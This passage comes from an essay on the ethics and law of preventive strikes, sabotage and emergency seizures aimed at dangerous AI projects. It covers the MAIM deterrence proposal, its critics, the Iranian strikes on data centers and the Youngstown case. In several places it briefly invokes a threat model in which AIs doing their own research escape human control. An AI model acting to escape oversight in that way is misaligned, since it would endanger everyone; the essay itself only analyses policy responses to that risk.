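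Luban's argument has a larger gap when applied to a single raid. He compares a world in which states accept a general permission with one in which they don't, but one raid doesn't move everyone from the second world to the first. In the earlier model of precedent cost, he gives good reasons to think that the number of later temptations (N) and the harm of each attack (L) would be large, but no reason to think that a particular act would much increase the chance that others give in (Δq). Most governments rejected the American claim after 2002, so that effect can't be taken for granted. The argument is stronger against a published doctrine of striking dangerous AI projects, because a doctrine openly offers other states a rule.

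### Objections that need no imitators

David Rodin argued in "The Problem with Prevention", a chapter in a 2007 volume he edited with Shue, that appeals to good consequences cannot justify preventive war. To justify a war by its results, a government needs good grounds for expecting those results, and it almost never has them because the long-term effects of war are so hard to foresee. This objection applies whatever other states do afterwards.

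The evidence for Rodin's second premise is strong. Iraq did not have the expected weapons, and Luban notes that even the leaders of a threatening state may not know what they will want in a few years. A preventive war also destroys the evidence needed to test the forecast that motivated it. If bombers destroyed an AI project, nobody could find out afterwards whether its designers would have kept control.

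But if governments can't foresee the effects of bombing a laboratory, they can't foresee the effects of leaving it alone either. Uncertainty favors restraint only if we also assume that whoever proposes to kill people must bear the burden of proof. That assumption seems right when the deaths from attacking are nearly certain and the disaster the attack is meant to prevent is a guess. It becomes less decisive as the evidence for the disaster improves, or if the possible loss is extinction.

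In "Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent" (2006), McMahan argues that preventive war kills people who still have the right not to be killed. In his view, a person loses that right only by being morally responsible for a wrongful threat. When a preventive war begins, many of the soldiers it kills have threatened nobody and may not know of any plan to do so. McMahan allows for rare exceptions, because people preparing an unjust attack may already be doing wrong.

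An AI laboratory is a difficult case for this view. A researcher who knowingly builds something that might kill everyone seems more responsible for the danger than a conscript is for a war his government may start next year. But many researchers sincerely think their work is safe, and a technician who replaces broken chips may have no opinion about it. McMahan's objection is much stronger against assassinating researchers than against wrecking an unstaffed data center. It still applies to the data center, because the rival may retaliate and kill people who had no part in the project.

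Rodin's objection bears on p, the chance that the act averts the harm, and McMahan's bears on whether one may simply weigh the direct deaths against the lives saved. Neither adds to the damage the act would do as a precedent, so someone who found both convincing could oppose a raid while believing that no one would imitate it.

### Welfare and the comparison with humanitarian war

Delahunty and Yoo, both former lawyers in Bush's Justice Department, argue in *The "Bush Doctrine"* (2009) that preventive war can do more good than harm. They object that the UN Charter tries to reduce violence between states to zero, even when force would improve global welfare by stopping a state that is likely to cause greater harm later. They consider the Security Council hapless and see no use in waiting for it, and they point out that states have fought dozens or even hundreds of wars without its permission.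 Posner and Sykes, in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), use a formal model of decisions to attack "rogue" states to reach a more qualified conclusion, that it may be proper under certain conditions to widen self-defense to cover such attacks.

A cost-benefit defense of preventive war can't dismiss precedent, because it has to count any later wars the precedent leads to. Delahunty and Yoo accept that the worry about precedent may be reasonable, but reply that the UN Charter's way of dealing with it is unsatisfactory. Their complaint about the Security Council is fair, but it doesn't show that few such wars would follow.

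They also argue from consistency. Preventive war and humanitarian intervention both use force to protect civilians from mass violence, and critics object to both on the grounds that they set a dangerous precedent and that states will use them as a pretext. Yet many opponents of preventive war support humanitarian intervention. By this argument, if those objections do not rule out bombing Serbia to protect Kosovo, they do not rule out bombing a state that is preparing weapons of mass destruction.

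The comparison with humanitarian intervention does show that anybody who supported the Kosovo war can't treat pretext and precedent as conclusive objections to preventive war. But permitting preventive war would be more dangerous. Mass killing often leaves witnesses and graves before outsiders intervene, whereas a preventive attacker has to show that something would have happened. Delahunty and Yoo also concede that states are readier to fight for their own safety than for strangers. Kissinger made a similar point in the Washington Post, writing that nobody intervened in Rwanda or Darfur partly because no country felt directly threatened. Governments would therefore often use a permission for preventive war but rarely use one for humanitarian intervention. Russia also later used Kosovo as a precedent, so a reader could accept that the two kinds of war are alike and conclude that both are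 riskier than they look.

### Luban's exception for rogue states

Luban would still allow a preventive war against a rogue state, which he identifies by its militarism, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on that ideology and a growing capacity to threaten others. His model is Hitler's Germany. He thinks an attack by a state with all these features can be imminent, in the sense of very probable, even if it is years away.

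Luban shows that this redefinition is easy to misuse. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of attacking in any year and "imminent" means a probability of at least 80%. The chance of at least one attack in N years is 1 − 0.9^N, which passes 80% after a little more than 15 years. A government could therefore call almost any hostile neighbor an imminent threat by counting enough years. To prevent this, Luban asks for facts about what the rival intends and refuses to count the mere possibility that its intentions will change.

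Other limits follow from the aim of permitting as few wars as possible. Only the likely victim may attack. Saddam Hussein's Iraq looked like a rogue state, but the evidence suggested it would use new weapons against Iran or perhaps Israel. Luban therefore denies that the United States had the right to wage a preventive war against it. The danger must also be an armed attack on people's basic rights. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Japan could have justified attacking Pearl Harbor, since it feared the US Navy would cut off its imports.

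Luban's position is less unusual among philosophers than it may sound. Byrne, reviewing the Shue and Rodin volume, counts four essays that accept preventive war within certain limits, although he calls Shue's conditions unrealizable. But the attacker usually decides whether the conditions hold. A Hoover Institution essay defending the Iraq war agreed that a right to stop merely potential threats would "wreak havoc on international security". Requiring more than a potential threat was sensible, but it restrained nobody, since the essay then found considerable evidence that Iraq would commit further aggression if it kept developing weapons of mass destruction, based partly on a former diplomat's opinion of Saddam Hussein's personality.

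### An exception for one country

A leading power can try to avoid setting a precedent by claiming that it alone has the right to attack preventively. It might say that it has unique responsibilities, or that only it could destroy a dangerous AI project without starting a wider war. If other states accepted this claim, they could not use its attack to justify their own.

Other countries have little reason to accept a right to preventive war that one country reserves for itself. The Nation's *Letter to America* asks whether American policymakers really believe that everybody else will obey universal rules while Washington opts out at will. Kissinger had more sympathy for American leadership, but he told the Senate that the most powerful nation had a special obligation to justify itself by principles "that transcend the assertion of preponderant power". Four years later he wrote in the Washington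 Post that other countries had rejected the wider right of self-defense because one country had written the definition and kept the right to apply it.

The reason for striking an AI program makes it especially hard for one state to defend claiming the right to strike for itself alone. If a program is dangerous because nobody could control the result, a Chinese official can give that reason as well as an American one. To keep the right for itself, the United States would need a further premise about who may act. A rule that the strongest state may act would transfer the right to China if China became the strongest, and a rule that the most trustworthy state may act would let every government claim the right by calling itself the most trustworthy.

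If other states reject the exception, they can insist that the ban applies to everybody, which may leave it intact, or they can claim the same exception. The American Conservative's *The U.S. Should Reject Preventive War* records a disagreement about which response is more likely. The strategist Steven Metz predicted that an American attack on North Korea or Iran would make the law of armed conflict "meaningless", although the law had survived Israel's raid in 1981. Daniel Larison replied that the United States had already waged a preventive war in 2003 without prompting others to imitate it. Larison had the better argument about whether the law would suddenly collapse, but a preventive war could still weaken a norm without destroying it.

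If a country claimed a right to preventive war for itself alone, its own later leaders could use the precedent even if other countries ignored it. At a 2002 Senate hearing, Joe Biden, who chaired the committee, worried that a broadly worded resolution on Iraq would let future presidents of either party cite his vote. He wanted the text to make clear that it did not rest on a doctrine of preemption. Similarly, an American president who trusts himself to bomb only truly dangerous AI laboratories would leave the same authority to successors whose judgment he can't vouch for.

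### The reason for an AI strike, written as a rule

The simplest general rule that would justify the attack is that a state may attack a program it believes could become uncontrollable. Many states could use this rule. The United States could invoke it against China, China against any leading American laboratory, Russia against data centers in Ukraine or Germany, and North Korea against those in South Korea. Iran gave no such reason when it attacked Amazon's data centers in March 2026, but under this rule it could have given one.

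The first repair is to replace "believes" with a requirement for evidence that outside experts could examine. This excludes Russia's claim against an ordinary German data center, which has no advanced AI, but it doesn't protect the leading laboratories. Barnett and Scher argue that superintelligence would by default escape control. That argument applies to any developer, so Beijing could cite these American researchers in a case against American companies.

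The rule could also require that the disaster be probable within a stated period, such as a year. Without a time limit, by Luban's arithmetic, a small yearly risk would eventually add up to a probable disaster. This condition would rule out attacks on small or early projects, including most of those that weaker states could hope to build. It would leave only the most advanced projects open to attack, so a country would become more exposed the further ahead it got.

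If the rule also required a threat to people's lives or basic rights, it would exclude a government whose real complaint is that a rival's AI will make it poorer or less influential. It would rule out a Chinese strike to prevent American economic dominance, and an American strike to keep a commercial lead. But either government could still say that it feared a catastrophe.

Luban's requirement that only the potential victim may attack greatly restricted who could justify attacking Iraq, but it barely restricts who could justify an attack to stop an uncontrolled AI. If such an AI could kill everyone, every country is a potential victim, so all 193 members of the UN meet the requirement.

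Hostile intent would be a far stronger condition. Kegley argues in *Preemptive War* that only an adversary's aggressive actions justify force, never its capabilities alone. Luban's exception also depends on deliberate aggression. If the AI rule required hostile intent, it would permit almost no attacks on commercial laboratories or government research projects. This condition would best prevent abuse, but if the government that wrote the rule did so because it feared an accident, the rule would also forbid the attack it was meant to allow.

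The drafters could try to rescue that case by replacing hostile intent with recklessness, so that a state becomes a target if it continues after clear warnings. Luban's discussion of states that carelessly fail to suppress terrorists shows how far such a rule could reach. If carelessness were enough, the United States could have invaded Russia over its black market in uranium, and perhaps Pakistan and Saudi Arabia as well. A state that knowingly emitted large amounts of greenhouse gases might also become a lawful target. To avoid these results, the drafters would have to limit the rule to AI and explain why other deadly risks don't count.

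They could finally require the attacker to halt its own comparable work first and accept inspection. That would exclude the United States and China while they kept racing, and so rule out the most likely self-serving claims. Most other states could not carry out the strike. Russia might qualify, since it has long-range missiles and no leading AI project to give up. The attacker would still be judging its own evidence, its rival's recklessness and its own compliance, unless the rule gave those decisions to someone else, as the institutional scheme Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed in 2004 would.

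## Would attacks on AI projects be imitated?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the scheme of deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, is the closest thing to a published rule for attacking AI projects. It gives no country an exclusive right to sabotage. If the scheme worked as intended, China would threaten American projects for the same reason the United States threatened Chinese ones, so imitation is part of the design. The danger for restraining norms is that imitators would attack projects, or use methods, that Hendrycks and colleagues never meant the scheme to cover.

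### A threat presented as a fact

Hendrycks and colleagues order the threats by severity. Intelligence agencies first spy on a rival's project, then move to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centers come next, although Hendrycks and colleagues think them probably unnecessary. In dire circumstances, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the least severe steps gives the other side a chance to stop before anyone is killed.

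Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) mostly describe it as a situation that already exists, whether or not anyone has announced it. They argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage and that no great power will let a rival gain total dominance without acting to stop it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the argument, makes a similar prediction about artificial superintelligence (ASI): states that want to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". If governments are going to do this anyway, a paper that points it out does very little to erode the norms against it.

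But Hendrycks and colleagues have also urged the United States to act on the prediction. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they argue that Washington "must make clear" that it will retaliate against any rival's destabilizing AI project, and should expand its capacity for cyberattack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the forecast that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should, and notes that the original paper defended both. The two are hard to separate in practice because officials read forecasts too. A Chinese planner who learns that American strategists regard sabotage as the default has reason to expect it, and a government that no longer expects its rival to hold back has less reason to hold back itself.

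### Self-defense or coercion

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a threat to sabotage another country's AI development is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this objection "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even neutralize their nuclear forces. Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully.

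The developer might also lose control of its AI, most plausibly during what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, when AIs do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. In either case, other states would face the consequences of a decision they had no part in. So Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the coercive act and the threat of sabotage as a way to keep some balance of power.

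Ordinary arms races rarely pose this problem. A country that falls behind in tanks can usually catch up, whereas it might get no second chance against a rival with superintelligence. But the reply depends on treating what a program could lead to as the goal of the people running it. A company that automates its research to beat a competitor to market isn't seeking world domination, even if a foreign intelligence service can't tell the difference. The reply is also a version of the balance-of-power argument that Walzer rejected, though the stakes are much higher than those the statesmen he had in mind faced.

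Many governments could use this justification for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that even a state's allies would have grounds for grave concern about a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them as well. France could then defend sabotaging an American project with the same argument as Russia. They also warn that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's program or stealing its models. They think MAIM would lower that risk by giving such countries milder options first. That may be right, but MAIM also gives them a respectable argument that they were entitled to act.

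Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change because norms adapt to strategic realities, and they point out that Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They predict that governments will become more accepting of sabotage "in the name of self-preservation", and that saboteurs will then have little trouble justifying themselves. They would welcome this erosion of norms because they think greater vigilance about superintelligence would make up for it. Whether it would depends on how narrow the new exception for sabotage stayed.

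Advocates of MAIM have already used an attack on uranium enrichment as a model for attacks on computing. In an essay published exactly three months after American bombers hit Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, they describe MAIM as analogous to American "preemption" of that program, though "prevention" would have been the better word. This is only an essay, and Hendrycks had proposed MAIM before the bombing, so the strikes gave him an illustration and not the idea.

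### A threshold that nobody can see

The RAND researchers also doubted that the threat would work. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious threshold for attacking, so each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, ready to act on ambiguous signs. Rehman and colleagues added that a country might not give in even to a believable threat, because stopping its program would leave it about as badly off as losing the program to sabotage.

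In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja blame most of these dangers on the race to superintelligence, which would make governments afraid of each other with or without MAIM. They name a threshold, the start of a recursion, and cite projections that the recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and adversaries seem unwilling to test the limit. Much of the law also restrains people despite relying on vague words like "reasonable".

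An ambiguous threat to attack AI projects differs from a vague legal standard, which people can live under because a court will eventually decide what it means in their case. No court is likely to decide in time whether a Chinese laboratory's research has become autonomous enough to justify an attack. The attacker would decide, probably on secret evidence, and a third government could not tell whether the attacker was enforcing a rule or attacking a competitor. The threat might therefore deter a rival quite well without producing a rule that anyone else could follow.

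Secrecy causes a similar problem. Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because a developer fears losing the project whoever is responsible. But other states can learn an unidentified saboteur's method without learning what limits the saboteur intended.

Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with many of its benefits taking years to turn into usable power. If he is right, allowing attacks at the decisive moment would mean allowing them whenever a government can persuade itself that the latest step was decisive.

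He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence because it depends on a readiness to act first. Nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, which made attacking first pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but say it is a mistake to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation.

The difference is fundamental to the ban on force, though, because a nuclear power that promises to retaliate is threatening force only after someone else has broken the ban, while a state that promises to bomb a laboratory is threatening to break the ban itself. The International Court of Justice reasoned in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat of force is illegal if the force would be illegal, though it declined to judge the policy of nuclear deterrence as such. By that reasoning, a promise to answer an armed attack can be lawful, but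 a promise to bomb a research project that has attacked nobody almost certainly is not.

### Whether anyone would need an example

If states have strong enough reasons to sabotage each other, they will do it without a precedent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side gets more by sabotaging, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0). So both sabotage and get 1, when they could have had 3. In Root's model too, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

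A precedent does no harm in a game like this, because sabotage is worthwhile even against a rival that is certain to hold back. In the earlier example, by contrast, a raid elsewhere could start a fight just by making each side less sure that the other would hold back. The dispute over precedent in AI is partly about which of these games the great powers are playing.

Root's further models, which add repeated play, new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first, make the contest even less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that both sides share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. But the model has only two players, and no outsider can punish them. Real saboteurs might lose trade, allies or access to bases. A norm against sabotage makes such penalties more likely, and if it made them large enough, it could turn the unstable contest into one where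 cooperation is possible.

Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM will constrain anybody, taking the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker for simplicity. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If both of these hold, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252.

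For norms, the first two numbers matter more than the final one. Together they imply a 42% chance that China will carry out attacks serious enough to set the United States back six months, and other governments could learn from those attacks even if Washington refused to back down. The estimates are one researcher's personal judgments, and they are less independent than multiplying them assumes because, as Delaney notes, China will be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Still, someone who accepts them should think a test of the norm is fairly likely, even though MAIM probably won't work as intended.

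The first attacks on AI projects would most likely be cyberattacks. Delaney thinks that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie far outside the accepted rules. On that view, the precedent set by cyber sabotage would do little harm because the practice is already common, while the precedent set by a physical strike would do much more.

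This is broadly persuasive, but "cyberattack" covers both stealing a rival's secrets and wrecking its machines. Governments tolerate a great deal of such theft, but sabotage is much rarer, which is why people still talk about Stuxnet. A campaign of sabotage against AI laboratories could make destruction as routine as spying. Fighting over something else could also change what seems acceptable. Delaney remarks that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already begun.

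### When sabotage counts as force

Lawyers usually decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by asking whether its scale and effects resemble those of a physical attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts, takes this approach and gives most weight to how severe the harm is. It also considers how directly and quickly the harm follows, and whether the operation has a military character. Under this test, malicious software that set a data center on fire would count as force for the same reason a bomb would, but software that made a model slightly worse at mathematics almost certainly would not.

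Much of what a saboteur might do to an AI project falls between those cases. An operation could ruin months of training and cost the developer billions of dollars without causing visible physical damage. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as a use of force, and the Netherlands said much the same that year about operations with very serious financial or economic effects. Other governments put more weight on physical damage. Indirect harm complicates things further, because a power cut aimed at a data center might also affect a hospital, and a secretly corrupted model might give bad advice to doctors or engineers.

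Sabotage that falls short of force may still be unlawful intervention, and the attacker would then need a legal justification. The law of countermeasures allows a state to break an obligation toward another state, without using force, to make that state stop breaking the law. This doesn't help the first saboteur much, because no general rule of international law forbids building advanced AI, but it may well help the victim. If China unlawfully corrupted an American training run, the United States could claim a right to do something similar to a Chinese one until China stopped.

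The first saboteur might instead plead necessity. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may use this plea if breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The plea cannot excuse breaking the most basic rules of international law, which are usually thought to include the ban on aggressive force, so it is useful only for milder kinds of sabotage.

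Hungary pleaded necessity before the International Court of Justice to justify abandoning a dam project with Czechoslovakia on environmental grounds. In 1997 the Court rejected the plea because Hungary's fears were too uncertain, though it said that even a distant danger could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. Someone who thinks that superintelligence will inevitably escape control could try to use that reasoning. But the Court added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity anyway, because it had helped to bring the situation about. A government racing to build the same kind of AI would have this problem too, so the plea would suit a worried country outside the race better than either of the two leading competitors.

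### Drones over the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran's wartime drone strikes hit three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. These are the best-known physical attacks on data centers so far, and they had nothing to do with MAIM. Iran gave legal reasons for treating such sites as targets.

During a war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. This test is hard to apply to large commercial data centers, since the same building may serve an army, a bank and an airline. An attacker also has to weigh the expected harm to civilians, which can reach people far from the building who depend on its services.

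The attacks show that data centers are exposed and that a government under attack may be willing to hit them. They also show that a state can describe a commercial data center as a military objective in ordinary legal language, without any new theory of AI. A government that wanted to destroy a rival's AI project could therefore wait for a war, or provoke one, and then say the project's data center was helping the enemy fight.

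Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers are poor evidence that fear of AI will lead governments to attack one another in peacetime, since Iran was retaliating in a war. Later attacks don't show that others learned from Iran, either. When Ukraine hit Yandex in October, it had a much closer example in Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers, and it would have had reason to retaliate even without an example. If the Gulf attacks have made data centers seem like normal targets, that should show in how third governments respond to the next such attack, especially those with no stake in the war.

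### An American proposal and two Chinese replies

Stokes's proposal is closer to the AI case, although headlines have been unclear about what he recommended. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27, 2026. One of the paper's nine recommendations is that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Such an exercise would not commit anyone to an attack, and could just as easily persuade the participants that an attack would be a disaster.

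The recommendation came with talk of force, however. According to a commentary by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), the options in the report range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that American agencies should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action, and acknowledged that it could drag the two countries into a full-scale war. He was advising them to prepare for the decision, not claiming that the United States should already have made it.

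Some of the report's own findings weaken the case for strikes. CNAS concludes that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which might not be feasible. It also judges that China is not pursuing AGI nearly as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley is, and might never do so. A government that believed both findings would have trouble calling a Chinese data center a mortal threat.

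The reasoning also applies to whichever country is behind. Wilkins quotes a passage about what a "laggard state" could do to the leader, including sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and another suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States. But the Guancha commentary repeats an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the United States leads China by months, so by the report's reasoning, China is the country that currently has a reason to consider sabotage.

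Stokes also relied on a kind of precedent, arguing that if China got AGI first, the United States would be legally and normatively justified in stealing the technology because of China's own alleged record of stealing American intellectual property. Most rivals could make a similar argument without adopting a new doctrine, since they have plenty of past wrongs to cite.

The sharpest Chinese replies came from commentators. Guancha called the idea reckless and said that technological competition is no reason to start a war, though it noted that a think-tank report is not American policy. Its objection appealed to existing norms of international relations, and norms normally survive challenges because people appeal to them in this way.

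Hu Xijin (2026), the former editor of the *Global Times*, a Chinese party newspaper, went further. In an article on the Phoenix news site, he argued that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, then targets in the United States. He wanted Chinese think tanks to publish equally pointed proposals, and he urged China to expand its nuclear arsenal faster. Hu wrote as a private citizen and observed that officials on neither side discuss such showdowns in public, so his article is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

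Hu's proposal is better evidence of how one proposal can lead to another. He copied the American choice of target but not the reason for it, since he said nothing about stopping dangerous AI. He also widened the target, because most American data centers in the Asia-Pacific are in other countries, whose governments might have had no part in the original attack. Hu insisted that he was trying to prevent a war by making the consequences of starting one obvious, and Hendrycks and Khoja say much the same about MAIM.

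Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May, and the Taiwanese outlet i-Media (愛傳媒, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that their officials were meanwhile preparing a first formal round of AI safety talks for mid-September. A few weeks of alarming commentary had not stopped the diplomacy, but officials would probably have reacted quite differently to a published American doctrine of striking data centers.

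### Which attacks would spread

A declared threat of sabotage could conceivably become a stable rule, but only if the two leading powers accepted the same limit on AI research, could check each other's compliance, and refrained from sabotaging anything else. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to such a rule. They recommend talks to clarify the red lines and inspections of data centers, and they argue that states won't accept these measures until the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to. They may be right about the incentive, but the order is risky because the sabotage would start before anyone had agreed on what it was enforcing, and the first few attacks would strongly influence what others believed the rule to be.

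Even the precautions have mixed effects. Delaney suggests that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centers to be remote, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and not so well protected that rivals can't see or disrupt what happens inside. But this would give rivals less reason to hold back, which could make attacks more common. Mazarr would instead harden and disperse the data centers so that nobody could expect an attack to succeed. This would discourage attacks, but Hendrycks and Khoja fear that rivals would see heavy fortification as a sign that a country was preparing to race.

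In the historical cases, breaches spread most when many governments could use the same excuse against their own enemies, when they stood to gain from copying the breach, and when the first violator faced little punishment. Cyber sabotage of AI projects would meet all three conditions. Any country that fears a rival's progress could use the excuse, delaying that rival by a few months might be very valuable, and victims often can't prove who attacked them. I would therefore expect imitation, though it would be hard to distinguish from sabotage that governments would have tried anyway.

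A physical strike on either of the two leading powers would be much harder to copy. The excuse would be just as broad, but few governments could attempt such a strike, and any that did would risk nuclear war. William Hartung, an American arms analyst quoted by Guancha, called strikes on Chinese data centers reckless because of that risk. Fear of retaliation would be the main restraint, whatever happened to the norm.

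Data centers in weaker countries have no such protection. Suppose the United States bombed one in a small state because a Chinese company was using it to train an advanced model. The host could do little in return, and some Western governments might express understanding, as several did after the strikes on Iran in 2025. Russia or Turkey could then give the same reason for destroying a data center in a neighboring country, with little fear of retaliation.

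## Would seizing computing power by emergency order set a precedent?

A government that fears an AI project on its own territory can order the developer to halt, take control of the chips or take over the company. The owner can then ask a court to reverse the decision, which the target of a foreign airstrike can't realistically do. Unlike an airstrike, a seizure would probably set a precedent mainly for later officials of the same government, who would inherit the powers and the legal arguments but might have quite different purposes. Most other governments already have emergency powers over companies on their own soil and have little need of a foreign example.

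### What an American president could order

An American president would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the Act's powers. Agencies routinely use the mildest, which gives government orders priority, so that a cloud provider would have to run a military job before its other customers' work. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defense requires. He might use the allocation power to send chips to one AI developer and deny them to another. The government rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but it has seldom done more than prioritize its orders, so courts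 have hardly tested the Act's limits.

The Act no longer authorizes the president to requisition property, because Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to take possession of computing power would need another law. The Selective Service Act lets the government take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill a mandatory military order. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, though it is unclear whether a data center would count. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. He could use it to freeze a Chinese company's servers in Virginia, but it gives him little power over an American company's own chips. Courts do enforce such limits.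 In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, which rested on the 1977 Act.

The government can also take property for public use and pay for it. Congress has to authorize the taking, but the procedure can be quick. Under a 1931 law, the government becomes the owner once it files a declaration in court and deposits its own estimate of the value, and the two sides argue about the price later. The price is the main restraint, since the leading AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

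### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a nationwide strike called by the steelworkers' union was to begin, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). He argued that weapons and the atomic energy program needed steel and that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in combat. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. One was the Defense Production Act, which then still included a requisition power, but the government called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

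The Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither supported this order. Congress had considered emergency seizures for labor disputes in 1947 and rejected them. The government had argued that the owners could sue for compensation if the seizure proved unlawful, but the Court replied that earlier cases cast doubt on their right to recover anything. Owners are therefore less sure of compensation when a seizure is unlawful than when it is lawful.

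Later courts have relied most on Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, which sorted presidential acts into three categories. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he defies the will of Congress, because he has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already set out other ways to seize a plant.

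In the case, the government relied mainly on the precedent of President Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of a California aircraft plant, which Jackson had defended as Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson now wrote that the two seizures differed so much that the earlier one was not a precedent. He added that a judge can't treat an advocate's press statements as authority, even if the judge had been that advocate. Black answered more bluntly that even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission, Congress had not lost its power to make the laws.

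*Youngstown* is the best evidence that a court can stop an emergency seizure from becoming a precedent, even during a war. But the ruling protects the role of Congress more than it protects owners. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions". If an AI accident frightened Congress into passing a law broad enough to authorize seizing data centers, the next president could do so legally.

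### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

Jackson had warned about emergency precedents eight years earlier. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had defied a military order excluding people of Japanese ancestry from much of the West Coast. Jackson dissented, arguing that an unconstitutional military order would probably last no longer than the emergency, but that a court which approved it would turn a passing incident into constitutional doctrine. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon", available to any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. If Jackson was right, a president's seizure of data centers would set a more dangerous precedent if the courts upheld it than if they struck it down.

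No later American government has interned citizens for their ancestry. In 2018 the Supreme Court called *Korematsu* gravely wrong, but in the same ruling it upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, and two dissenting justices accused the majority of repeating *Korematsu*'s logic.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government grows like a ratchet, taking new powers in a war or depression and afterwards giving up only some of them, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. Besides higher spending, laws, agencies, court rulings and public expectations also survive, and one crisis can supply the tools for the next. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to cut off commerce with Germany. In March 1933, with the country at peace, Roosevelt cited it to close every bank in the United States, and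 Congress approved the new use three days later.

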